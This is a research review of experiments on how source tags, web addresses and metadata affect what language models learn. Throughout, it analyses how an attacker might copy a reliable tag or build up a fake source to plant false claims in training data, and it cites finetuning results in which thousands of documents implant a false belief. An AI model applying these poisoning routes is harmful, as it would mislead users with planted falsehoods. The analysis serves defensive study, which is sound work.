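Another experiment in the same paper suggests a reason. After training on a single wording of a description of a chatbot's behaviour, GPT-3 could not follow the description, even when the data repeated that wording hundreds of times. It scored at most 6%, compared with 2% without training. Adding varied paraphrases raised the score to 17%. The TechNews data contained no paraphrases, so if the follow-up lacked them too, the model may have been unable to act on either source's account, in which case the marker could not have shown much effect.

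Some later papers build on the alias experiment without testing the tags. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reuses its questions with the one-billion-parameter model Llama 3.2. The experimenters finetuned the model on several groups of aliases in turn, and found that its activations for a test question reflected how recently it had been trained on that alias. This effect persisted after further training on mixed data. The finding shows that training in stages can itself affect a model's activations, which is a reason to treat the result for the never-seen tag carefully. It does not explain the difference between the reliable and unreliable tags, because the model in the original experiment was trained on both sets of stage 2 definitions at the same time.

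Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, offer another interpretation, in which the model infers a source's reliability as the best explanation of its training data. They tested this kind of inference by training GPT-4o, a fairly capable model, on descriptions of three invented chatbots, then showing it examples of each chatbot's behaviour and asking for the chatbot's name. GPT-4o reliably identified only the one that always answers in German.

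In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) finetuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice prompts in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 16% for models trained without notes. The nonsense word "Florp" worked just as well as "Reward" when models were trained with it.

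The note's reliability in training mattered here too. On a set of science questions, one model followed the misplaced note 5% of the time if the note had been right half the time in training, and 95% of the time if it had always been right. With the note removed, that model still answered 86% of the questions correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the dependence.

Jia and Wu also tested labels that the model had not trained on. One model trained with "Reward" followed a misplaced "Quality: High" on 80% of questions and a misplaced star rating on 91%. The alias experiment used identical tags in both stages, so nobody knows whether a model in training would treat a marker that only resembles a reliable one, such as an attacker's imitation of a publisher's tag, in the same way.

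These figures are much larger than the gaps in the alias experiment, but they measure a different effect, because the label was in the prompt when the model answered. The same was true of the definitions in the version of the alias experiment that put them before the questions. An attacker could exploit this dependence only by getting a label into the user's prompt. The study shows that finetuning readily teaches a model to rely on a meaningless string, but it gives no evidence that the string changes how much the model learns from the surrounding text.

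For that, the alias experiment remains the main source, set against the largely negative result for realistic documents in *Believe It or Not*.

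## Why a tag can change the effect of a training step

In the alias experiment, the model learned to predict definitions under both tags equally well but relied more on those under the reliable tag. A training step on the definition of bgn as Charles Darwin must therefore have improved the model's answers about bgn more than a step on the definition of qwe as Marie Curie improved its answers about qwe. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest two mechanisms that could produce this difference, one involving the directions in which different texts move the weights and the other involving where in the weights the model stores facts. They also consider a simpler interpretation, in which the model came to treat the tags as something like "true" and "false".

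### How a step on one text affects another

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, showing how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased. The simplest training program multiplies the gradient by a step size, h, and subtracts the result from the weights. If the program takes such a step on a definition, the loss on a related question changes by roughly

change in question loss ≈ −h × (definition gradient · question gradient)

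The dot product in brackets multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It equals the length of one gradient times the length of the other times the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the two texts move the weights in the same direction. If the cosine is 0, a small training step on the definition has no effect on the answer to the question, and if it is below 0, the step makes the answer worse.

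In an invented example, h is 0.01, the definition's gradient has length 2, and the question's has length 3. The cosine between them is 0.20 under the reliable tag and 0.05 under the unreliable one. One step lowers the question loss by 0.01 × 2 × 3 × 0.20 = 0.012 under the reliable tag and by 0.003 under the unreliable one. For a one-token answer, a reduction of 0.012 makes the right answer about 1.2% more probable. If a hundred steps all had the same effect, its probability would more than triple under the reliable tag and rise by about a third under the unreliable one. Real gradients change during training, so this example only shows how a small difference can build up.

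The same step lowers the definition's own loss by h times the square of its gradient's length, which is 0.04 under either tag. This reduction doesn't depend on the cosine between the definition's gradient and the question's, so two definitions can have the same training loss and still differ in how much they help with questions.

Even without tags, a model can use some of the facts it recalls more than others. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which help a model infer other things, from "inert" facts, which the model can recall but which don't help it in a given task. How easily a simple linear method could read facts from the model before finetuning predicted this kind of generalisation better than recall did.

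The formula is only approximate for the alias experiment. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used Adafactor, a training algorithm that rescales the gradient before changing the weights, so each step pointed in a somewhat different direction than the formula assumes. Each step also combined the gradients of 256 examples.

### Why ordinary training might align gradients

The formula explains what alignment would do, but not why training would produce it. Part of the answer may come from research on meta-learning, which looks for starting weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, worked out what happens when a program takes one step on a first batch and then another on a second. The first step has already moved the weights, so the second batch's gradient is slightly different from what it would have been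 at the start:

second gradient ≈ original second gradient − h × (H × first gradient)

Here H is a matrix that describes how the second batch's gradient changes as the weights move. Nichol and colleagues found that, averaged over the random choice of batches, this extra term moves the weights towards values where the dot product of the two gradients is larger. Several ordinary steps in a row therefore slightly favour weights from which learning one batch also helps with the other. This effect grows with the step size and the number of steps, though the approximation holds only while their product is small.

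The Reptile algorithm takes several steps on one task before moving to another, so it aligns examples from the same task. Stage 1 of the alias experiment did not group examples this way, so the push toward alignment would apply to every pair, including the definition of abc as Socrates and the questions whose answers place abc in the UK.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the ordinary training loss makes the tags differ in effect. Under the reliable tag, the training questions about xyz become easier if learning that xyz is Cleopatra also moves the model towards Cleopatra's answers. Under the unreliable tag, the training questions about abc become harder if learning that abc is Socrates moves the model towards Socrates's answers. Training can therefore align the gradients of definitions and questions more easily under the reliable tag, and this alignment may carry over to new definitions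 with that tag.

The size of the batches may matter too. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied the simplest form of batch training. They showed that, when the steps are small, its average path stays close to the path that would minimise a slightly different loss:

effective loss = C + (h/4) × ‖∇C‖² + [(N − B)/(N − 1)] × (h/4B) × Γ

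C is the ordinary loss, ‖∇C‖² is the squared length of its gradient, N is the number of training examples and B is the batch size. Γ measures how much the gradients of individual examples vary around their average. The last two terms arise because the program takes steps of finite size. Researchers call the effect implicit regularisation because nobody writes these terms into the program.

The last term penalises disagreement between examples, and halving the batch size roughly doubles this penalty. But training can reduce Γ by aligning the gradients or by shortening them all, so the penalty favours alignment only if the gradients' lengths stay about the same.

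This theory is only loosely connected to the alias experiment. Smith and colleagues tested it on image classifiers, and they call one of their assumptions "an extreme approximation" because it requires the step size multiplied by the number of batches in a pass to be small. They suggest that the same method could help analyse algorithms that rescale gradients, but they did not do this.

A developer could also create alignment on purpose. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) describes a training objective meant to make one gradient step on a statement have the same effect as putting the statement in the prompt. For example, after a step on "Bob works at Best Buy", the model should answer a question about whether Bob works at an electronics store as if the sentence were in its prompt. The alias experiment had no such objective, so any similar effect there came from ordinary training.

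### What the measurements showed

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured gradient alignment directly. After stage 1, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, they computed the gradient of the loss on each new definition and on the questions about the same alias. Over ten runs, the two gradients had a higher dot product and a higher cosine when the definition had the reliable tag. The paper shows these differences only in plots, so the cosines in the invented example don't indicate the real values.

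They also measured the squared distance between the gradients, which is closer to the quantity in Smith and colleagues' theory. The distance was about the same or possibly larger under the reliable tag, though it should have been smaller if alignment were the full explanation.

This is probably because gradients under the reliable tag were longer. The squared distance between two gradients is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their dot product. With lengths of 2 and 3 and a cosine of 0.05, that is 4 + 9 − 0.6 = 12.4. If the cosine rises to 0.20 and the definition's gradient grows to length 3, the squared distance becomes 9 + 9 − 3.6 = 14.4, so the gradients are further apart even though they are better aligned.

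For the people in stage 1, all three measures gave the same result, with better alignment and a smaller distance under the reliable tag. This is arguably the fairer test of the theory, since the implicit penalty acts only on training examples. The result is also less surprising, because the stage 1 questions contradicted every definition that carried the unreliable tag.

The measurements for new people show that the tag had begun to matter before stage 2 started, but they do little to explain why. Two gradients are aligned when a small step on one text helps with the other, which is roughly what the experiment had already found from the model's answers. We still need to know how stage 1 produced the alignment, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues say is unclear.

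Measuring gradient alignment between the definition of bgn and questions about other aliases would have shown whether the reliable tag specifically helps the model learn who bgn is, or makes a step on any definition more useful for answering questions in general. The researchers could not compute alignment for all pairs of examples because the gradients take up too much memory.

### Why the batch-size result is inconclusive

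If implicit regularisation causes the alignment, larger batches should weaken the effect of the tag. Increasing the batch size from 256 to 16,000 makes the last term in the formula more than 60 times smaller. The factor (N − B)/(N − 1) reduces it further, because a batch of 16,000 contains almost the whole dataset. The tag's effect nearly disappeared at that size, which fits the theory, but this could also be because the model learned less well overall.

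Two other experiments would test the theory better. The first is to increase the step size. The strength of the penalty depends on the step size divided by the batch size, so larger steps should restore some of the tag's effect, at least until the batches become very large. The second is to keep the large batches and add the penalty to the loss explicitly. Smith and colleagues did something similar with an image classifier, using small steps instead of large batches, and its accuracy on new images improved. If an explicit penalty restored the tag's effect in the alias experiment, the case for implicit regularisation would be much stronger.

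### Storing tagged facts in different places

The second mechanism, selective retrieval, assumes that a model stores facts in its weights and retrieves them when it answers. In stage 1, the model might store definitions under the two tags slightly differently because the tags are different strings. Definitions under the reliable tag help with the training questions, so the model learns to rely on them more. In stage 2, the model stores new definitions under each tag in the same way as the old ones. It then answers questions about bgn better because bgn's definition has the reliable tag, and the model already relies more on definitions stored under that tag.

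A toy example shows how this fits with the gradient measurements. Suppose a model scores each possible answer by adding 0.8 times the support for it in one store to 0.2 times the support in the other. A training step that adds one unit of support for Darwin raises Darwin's score by 0.8 if it changes the first store and by 0.2 if it changes the second. This is the same four-to-one ratio as between the loss reductions of 0.012 and 0.003. The question's gradient is larger for weights that the model relies on more, so selective retrieval would itself produce a difference in alignment. We therefore can't use the gradient measurements to decide between the two accounts, and both may be right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly say that the first hypothesis is about why learning favours the effect and the second is about how the weights could represent it.

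*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives the storage assumption some support. It found evidence that finetuning on new facts mostly changes the feed-forward layers, which can work as a kind of lookup table. The attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, stayed fairly stable. Selective retrieval needs roughly this in stage 2, where the model has to learn new facts while its way of finding them stays much the same.

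There is also evidence that the layers where a model stores a fact affect which questions the fact helps it answer. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) taught models invented facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and asked what language people speak in John Doe's city. They also taught facts such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. Finetuning only the early layers helped with the first kind of question but not the second, and finetuning only the late layers did the opposite.

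Feng and colleagues also found that the model failed to learn how to use new facts in this way if every fact appeared in training after the text stating its implications. None of these experiments used source tags, so applying the result to them is an inference. If a model learns to draw on a tag's store by the same process, an attacker building up a new tag would need supporting text that arrives after at least some of the tagged claims.

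The picture of two separate stores is probably too simple. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* copied selected weights from a finetuned model into the original one and identified two routes to a newly learned fact. A model can add the information while it processes the name of the person or thing the fact is about, or recall it at the last token before the answer. Sometimes either route was enough, and sometimes the model needed both. A tag could affect one route but not the other.

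### What the probes rule out

In one version of selective retrieval, a model asked about qwe would retrieve the fact that qwe's definition came from an unreliable source, and then give the definition less weight. This would require the model's activations to contain some trace of the tag while it processes the question.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for this trace with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations. After stage 1, they gave the model test questions about the aliases and trained one probe to predict which tag had introduced each alias, and another to predict whether the alias had a definition at all. They tested the probes on aliases left out of the probes' training, where guessing would have been right half the time.

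Both probes failed with the standard order (tag, alias, name) but succeeded with the order alias, tag, name. The reversal curse is a likely explanation, since a model that has learned to predict the alias from the tag may be unable to predict the tag from the alias.

The tag changed what the model learned in both orders, although a linear probe could detect the tag in only one. A readable memory of the tag therefore can't be necessary for the effect, which makes the careful-reader version unlikely. In the main experiment, the tag perfectly indicated whether a definition was correct, so the probe's failure also suggests that the model was not working out whether an alias had a trustworthy definition. This evidence is not conclusive, because a linear probe can miss information that a model encodes in a more complicated way. Its success in the other order doesn't establish that the model used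 what the probe detected.

*Fresh in memory*, a later paper by Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, makes it less likely that linear probes are simply too crude to detect anything about a model's training history. After a model learned six groups of aliases in turn, linear probes distinguished the first group from the last with more than 90% accuracy, and with about 63% accuracy after 30 further passes through the mixed data. They also finetuned a model that had learned two groups in turn to say which group an alias came from, and it was right about 80% of the time on aliases left out of that finetuning. Differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence did not fully explain the signal.

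The study used a different model and trained it on questions instead of definitions, so its results are only loosely comparable with those of the tag probes. It also does not claim that models use this information when answering ordinary questions. Still, a trace of when a model learned something was easy to find, but a trace of which tag came with it was not, at least in the standard order.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore refine their hypothesis, suggesting that the model may have learned to retrieve definitions only from where those under the reliable tag are stored, which gives something close to random noise for every other alias. This version doesn't require the model to remember the tag. They acknowledge a weakness in it, since one might expect a probe to distinguish a real definition from noise.

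### Whether the tags come to mean "true" and "false"

A more intuitive reading is that the model could have learned in stage 1 that one tag means "is" and the other means "is not". It would then have interpreted the stage 2 definitions as "bgn is Darwin" and "qwe is not Curie", so it would be right not to conclude that qwe is Curie.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran the experiment with words that already carry these meanings. They skipped stage 1, replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not", and finetuned a model only on the stage 2 definitions. The model did better with "is" definitions than with "is not" definitions on the naming tests, but not on questions about attributes, such as the country where a person lived. The reliable tag had helped on both in the main experiment, so the ordinary words reproduced only part of the result. The attribute gap was small even in the main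 experiment, though, so this version may have missed a real difference.

More seriously, the account would not have predicted the result. Stage 2 contains no questions about the new aliases. The model can predict the definitions equally well whether or not it lets a tag's meaning affect its later answers, so the loss does not reward it for doing so. Even if the model learns that a tag means "false", we still need a mechanism to explain why a training step on a "false" statement teaches it less. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the account insightful but do not consider it a principled explanation.

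The result for the never-seen tag is also hard to explain on this account. A tag that means "true" should work better than one that means nothing, but in two-stage training the never-seen tag did better than the reliable tag on the naming test.

### What happens when an attacker copies a tag

None of these accounts involves a check on who wrote the tag. In a summary of their paper, Krasheninnikov and colleagues write that a model can better internalise text that only *seems* useful, for example because it shares features with text that really was useful. If an attacker copies a reliable tag exactly and puts it in front of a false statement of a similar kind, all three accounts predict that the statement will benefit from the tag as a true one would.

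The two explanations differ more about imperfect copies of a tag. If gradient alignment is responsible, the rest of the text matters too, because it also affects the gradient. Every definition in the alias experiment had the same short form, so the experiment did not test anything close to an attacker putting a copied tag above a long article. If retrieval is responsible, the copied tag has to be similar enough to the real one for the model to store the attacker's claim with the genuine claims.

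If the model has learned what the tag means, the exact string should matter much less, and another phrase that suggests reliability might work just as well. Jia and Wu found that models followed quality labels they had not trained on, which fits this prediction. But those labels were in the prompt, where a model can interpret them as it reads.

The accounts also imply different outcomes if a developer later trains the model on text in which the tag often accompanies errors. If the model keeps claims under that tag in a separate store, it should rely less on the whole store, which would weaken the attacker's old claims along with the true ones. If the tag only made the original training steps more effective, their effects are already in the weights, and discrediting the tag would protect the model only against new claims. On the meaning account, the model would have to connect each old claim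 with its tag before it could discount the claim, and the failed probes suggest that it often can't.

The alias experiment ended after stage 2, so it did not test this. A third stage could reverse the records of the two tags, using only new aliases, and the researchers could then ask about bgn and qwe again.

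## Web addresses and other source markers in pretraining

The alias experiment finetuned models on a few thousand short definitions with random tags. Pretraining uses far more text, and most of it comes with the web address it was crawled from, which developers could use as a marker. Several groups have pretrained models with addresses or similar labels next to each document. They wanted models that learn faster or are easier to control, so they did not plant false claims under different labels. Their results still show what a marker can do in pretraining, and one experiment with artificial data comes close to what an attacker would need.

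### From control codes to web addresses

Developers used source markers to steer models before using them to speed up training. Gao and colleagues recount that Keskar and colleagues put "control codes", such as the domain a text came from, in front of the pretraining documents of their 2019 model CTRL. A user could steer the output by starting a prompt with one of the codes. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues pretrained models with a different label, a score from a program that rates text by human preferences. Prompting with a high score made the model produce text that people preferred.

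Both methods need the label in the prompt to work as intended. Gao and colleagues wanted a model that would also work well without one. Their method, MeCo (short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown"), puts the domain name above each document for the first 90% of training. For the last 10%, the cooldown, the model trains on documents without domain names. Gao and colleagues left the domain-name tokens out of the loss because early trials that included them gave slightly worse results.

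The cooldown mattered a great deal. When Gao and colleagues trained a model with addresses on every document and tested it without them, it averaged 50.3% on ten question-answering tasks, versus 55.7% for a model trained in the standard way. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, its score fell from 42.7% to 28.8%. Either the model could not use much of its knowledge without an address, or it handled plain text badly because it had never trained on any. Which explanation is right would matter to an attacker, since users rarely put a web address in front of their questions.

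### How much the addresses helped

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text. MeCo averaged 56.7% on the ten tasks, one percentage point more than standard training. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so training with web addresses cut the data needed by a third.

The gain was uneven. Scores rose by 5.2 points on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, but fell by about 1 to 1.5 points on three other tasks. They rose by 3.3 points on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Each task had about 1,000 questions, so the standard error of a difference on one task is roughly two points if we treat the two models' answers as independent. The TruthfulQA gain is therefore only weak evidence that the addresses helped the model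 discount unreliable pages.

The same calculation gives a standard error of about 0.7 points for the ten-task average, although this is probably too high because both models answered the same questions. Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per setting. The better evidence is that the average also improved in models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and on three collections of web text.

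*URLs Help, Topics Guide* reports mixed results from an independent attempt, which trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using full addresses instead of domain names. When each test prompt included five worked examples, the model with addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match the standard model's final score. Without the examples, the final scores were nearly equal, at 46.9% and 46.7%. The paper also tested MeCo, which did no better than standard training when prompts included the examples and slightly worse when they didn't. It suggests that the different data, models and testing software might explain this.

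Web addresses can speed up pretraining, but the benefit depends on the setup and on how researchers test the model. A marker may therefore not have a fixed effect that an attacker could count on.

### Why random strings worked as well as names

Gao and colleagues then replaced each domain name with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", so that all documents from one site still shared a label. The average score was again 56.7%. They concluded that the label helps by marking which documents belong together, and that it doesn't need to be meaningful.

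A model learns nothing from a random string above one document, but if the string appears above 500 short biographies, the model can learn to predict dates, places and formal prose after it. The string gets its associations from the documents below it, much as the random tags did in the alias experiment.

An attacker who builds up a new source doesn't need a famous or trustworthy-sounding name, because the model can learn what the source is like from its documents. If the developer replaces addresses with random strings, imitating a famous name would be useless, since a lookalike domain would get an unrelated string. An attacker who wanted to exploit a famous site's reputation would have to get text onto the real site, for example in a comment.

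Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the faster learning. The model may learn to prioritise documents from useful sources, or it may organise what it learns better by grouping documents, without ranking the groups by quality. Only prioritising would help an attacker plant a false claim. When Gao and colleagues used short topic labels, such as "technology leader biography", the average was 56.6%. These labels don't identify a source, so the model did not need to distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones to get the benefit.

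The labels have to be fairly specific. Using only the ending of the domain, such as "org", reduced the average to 56.2%. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with quality scores. The researchers put a classifier's rating of each document's educational value above the text, either rounded to one of three levels or with an extra digit. The rounded ratings gave no benefit, averaging 46.6% compared with 46.7% for standard training, while the more precise ones raised the average to 47.3%. Full addresses did best, at 47.7%, and the domain name and the rest of the address each gave part of that gain.

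Some of the benefit may not come from source information. Fan and colleagues also put the same five new tokens before almost every training sequence. These tokens could not identify a document, but the average still rose to 47.1%. The trained model gave the tokens different amounts of attention depending on the quality of the document that followed, so it had apparently learned signs of quality from the text itself.

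A model might therefore learn to treat sources differently even if the developer removes every address. *The SMeL Test* makes the related argument that models trained without metadata have to distinguish sources mainly by superficial stylistic features. However, Fan and colleagues measured attention and test scores, which don't show whether the model learned less from the documents it recognised as poor.

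They also tried putting labels after the text. The model can't use a label at the end to predict the document, but it can learn to predict the label. Specific topic labels still raised the average to 47.3% there, while full addresses gave only 46.8%. In the alias experiment, the effect was also weaker when the tag came last, though the two experiments measured different things.

### Addresses in the prompt

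An address in the prompt also affects the output of a model trained with addresses. Gao and colleagues tested the finished MeCo model on four tasks, using prompts with no worked examples. They added the address of either the trivia site Fact Monster or 4chan, an anonymous message board with a reputation for offensive content.

| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
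|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 7.3 points higher when the prompt contained the trivia site's address than when it contained 4chan's. The lower score came from the model predicting the kind of answer a 4chan page would contain, rather than from a loss of knowledge, since its weights were identical in both cases.

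Gao and colleagues invented a suitable web address for each of their ten tasks, such as "www.socialskillsassessment.com" for a test of social reasoning. These addresses raised the MeCo model's average score from 56.7% to 57.2% but made almost no difference to the standard model. The MeCo model presumably relied on familiar words in the addresses, which random strings would lack. If it also relies on such words during training, a convincing lookalike domain might benefit from its name, but nobody has tested this.

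Steering also worked in a helpful direction, as both models produced less toxic text when the prompt included Wikipedia's address. The effect was stronger in the MeCo model.

As with other labels in prompts, these results don't show whether the model learned more from one site than from another. The model could have learned 4chan's claims and Fact Monster's equally well, and also learned when to repeat each.

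### Useful text mixed with junk

The best evidence from pretraining that a marker can change how much a model learns comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models from scratch on artificial biographies and estimated how much of this knowledge each model had stored:

capacity ratio = bits of knowledge stored ÷ number of parameters

For example, a model with 100 million parameters that stores 220 million bits has a capacity ratio of 2.2. The number of bits in a fact depends on the number of possible alternatives. The biographies used 200 possible birth cities, so a person's birth city contains log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. If the model gives the right city a probability of one half instead of one, it counts as storing one bit less.

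When the training data contained only useful biographies, the best capacity ratios were at least 2 if each fact appeared 1,000 times and at least 1 if each appeared 100 times. The wording usually varied between appearances.

Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven eighths of the training tokens junk. The junk consisted of biographies of people drawn at random from a separate set of 100 million, so most appeared no more than once and the model could learn almost nothing about them. In some runs, the researchers added a special token to the start of every useful biography.

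| Training text | Appearances of each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 1 |
| Junk, no token | 100 | as low as 1/20 |
| Junk, no token | 300 | about 1/3 |
| Junk, no token | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
| Junk, token on useful text | 100 | about 1/2 |
| Junk, token on useful text | 300 | about 1 |

At 100 appearances, the token increased the capacity for useful facts about tenfold. The model did better with 300 appearances and the token than with 1,000 appearances and no token. It had to learn during training, without being given the token's meaning, that the text after the token was worth storing.

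Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to the domain name "wikipedia.org" above every Wikipedia paragraph, and argue that a model could learn from such names which sites are rich in knowledge. They report that the token also helps when it is put on the junk instead of the useful text. This fits the idea that the token works by separating two groups of documents, so it doesn't have to look like a sign of quality to help the model learn the useful text.

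In this experiment, a biography was "useful" if its facts kept reappearing. The junk biographies were no less true than the useful ones, since all the people were invented. An attacker's false claim, repeated across many pages, would also be useful in this sense.

The token also made less difference as repetition increased, multiplying capacity by about ten at 100 appearances and by about three at 300. An attacker who can repeat a claim very often would therefore gain less from a marker. One who can place only a few copies might gain more, but this is unconfirmed because the experiment included no facts that appeared only once or twice after the token.

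There are also good reasons not to apply the tenfold figure to real training. As Gao and colleagues note, the data had only two artificial sources and no real addresses. The token separated them perfectly, whereas a real website usually contains both useful and useless pages. More importantly, no other text contradicted the useful biographies, whereas other text in real training data would contradict a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model remembers, which may be a poor guide to which of two conflicting claims it will believe.

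### When labels make a model worse

Training with labels can also make a model perform worse without them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* using artificial grammars, which are sets of rules that generate strings of symbols. Each grammar had five levels of rules, with two possible rule sets at each level, giving 32 possible grammars. A label could reveal which rule set had been used at a given level.

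The researchers trained small models with labels for none, one, three or all five of the levels. In the labelled training sets, half the strings had the labels and half had blank placeholders. They then gave each model the beginning of a new string, without labels, and checked whether it could complete the string grammatically.

| Levels labelled in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10-symbol prompt | 25-symbol prompt | 50-symbol prompt |
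|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

When prompts had only five symbols, the models trained with three or five labels almost always failed. Their performance recovered with longer prompts, and the models trained with one or three labels then did slightly better than the model trained with none.

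Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two parts:

p(answer | prompt) = sum over all labels of p(answer | prompt, label) × p(label | prompt)

A model can answer well without a label if it can infer from the prompt which label would have applied and has learned how to respond given that label. Training with labels makes it easier to learn how to respond given each one, but the model gets less practice at inferring labels because they are often supplied. The researchers checked this by training simple classifiers to predict the labels from the models' activations. At the start of a string, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five labels.

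The average loss on unlabelled strings was nearly the same for all the models, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the problem. The result also fits the finding in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that full addresses helped only when prompts included worked examples. But five meaningless symbols are a much harsher test than a real question, because even a short question about the Eiffel Tower gives the model the subject and the kind of answer expected.

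### What happens to a false claim

The same formula suggests what might become of a false claim that a model learned under an address. Suppose that the model gives "Rome" a probability of 90% when it knows that the text comes from the attacker's site, and 1% otherwise. A user asks where the Eiffel Tower is, with no address, and the model treats the question as 5% likely to belong to text from that site. The probability of "Rome" is then

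0.90 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 ≈ 5.5%

The numbers are invented, but this example illustrates how an address could weaken an attack. The better the model is at associating a claim with one site, the less the claim has to affect answers to ordinary questions. The attack would work better if the question resembled the site's own text. If the model treated the question as 50% likely to come from the site, the probability of "Rome" would be about 45%.

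A well-trained model might therefore know exactly what a dishonest website claims and almost never repeat it. In the alias experiment, by contrast, the tag affected answers to questions that didn't contain it. The junk experiment also differed, because its special token helped the model store more facts but did not put two sources in conflict.

But some of what a model learns with labels does carry over to prompts without them. MeCo models answer questions well without addresses after the cooldown. Higuchi and colleagues note that the preference scores used by Korbak and colleagues reduced toxic text even when the prompt contained no score. Neither result shows what happens to an individual fact, since an average over thousands of benchmark questions could rise whether a handful of planted claims became stronger or weaker.

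A direct test would randomly assign false claims to sites with good and bad records, pretrain a model on the documents with their addresses, and measure the internalisation gap after the cooldown. Comparing this model with one trained on the same documents without addresses would show whether the addresses had helped the claims spread or contained them.

The timing of the documents would also matter. Any false document the model trained on during the cooldown would carry no address, so a recorded address could not affect how the model learned it.

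### Teaching a model to name its sources

Metadata conditioning gives the model a source and trains it to predict the text. Source-aware training, which Khalifa and colleagues introduced in 2024, does the reverse. Fan and colleagues describe it as a short stage after pretraining that adds an identifier to each document so that the model can cite the documents behind its answers.

*DebugLM* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole datasets. Each dataset gets its own single-token tag, and every training example appears in two versions so that the model also learns to answer normally. When a developer puts a special token before a prompt, the model returns its answer and the tag of the dataset it associates with that answer.

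This ability may well require deliberate training, since linear probes could not detect the tags in the standard version of the alias experiment. A model that can name a source also won't necessarily give its claims less weight. It could trace the claim about Rome to an unreliable dataset and still answer "Rome" whenever nobody asks for the source.

### Source labels in a large model

At least one large model was pretrained on text with source labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company StepFun, describes a model that has 196 billion parameters and uses about 11 billion of them for each token. The developers put a short readable description above each training text, giving its type (such as code, book or web page), language, domain and source.

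For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, they trained the model to predict both the description and the text. After that, they kept the description in the input but computed the loss only on the text, because they assumed the model had already learned to use the descriptions.

StepFun's developers cite earlier research on faster training as their reason for using the labels. Their account of the method doesn't compare the model with one trained without the labels, so it gives no evidence about how much they helped at this scale, or whether the model learned some sources' claims better than others.

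It also doesn't specify how detailed the "source" label is. If the label names only a large collection, such as a web crawl, an attacker's page would have the same label as an encyclopedia entry from that crawl, and the model could not use the label to favour either one. If the label names individual websites, the model could learn how reliable each one is, and an attacker would have a reason to care which site carries the text.

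## Do credible sources and warnings matter when models train on realistic documents?

The pretraining experiments used real web addresses but planted no false claims, and the alias experiment planted claims only a few words long. Other researchers have trained models on thousands of realistic documents, such as news articles and forum threads, that all support one false claim. Some changed the sources that the documents cite, and others added warnings that the claim is false. Citing famous sources had almost no effect on whether the models learned to treat the claim as true, and most of the warnings had little effect either.

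### How synthetic document finetuning works

Synthetic document finetuning further trains a finished chat model on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then proposed kinds of documents that might exist in that world, generated ideas for each kind, wrote the documents and revised them.

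Each claim had 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them with a pretraining-style loss, usually starting from a fresh copy for each claim. Half of the training documents therefore supported a single claim, a far larger share than Graf and colleagues planted in pretraining or than an attacker on the open web could expect to plant.

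The 24 claims varied in plausibility. Some were egregious, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Subtle ones, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, would sound wrong only to someone who knew the subject. The rest concerned recent events. Some of these events happened before the model's original training data ended, so that data contradicted the claims. Others happened afterward, so the model had no knowledge that conflicted with the claims about them.

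To measure belief, the researchers asked direct questions and set tasks in which the claim mattered. For example, a model that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven. The researchers also warned the models that their recent training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Belief in most of the claims persisted throughout, but belief in the egregious ones was less robust. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that relied on it.

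Training on realistic documents can plant a false belief in a model. In this experiment, belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and more documents strengthened belief in the egregious claims.

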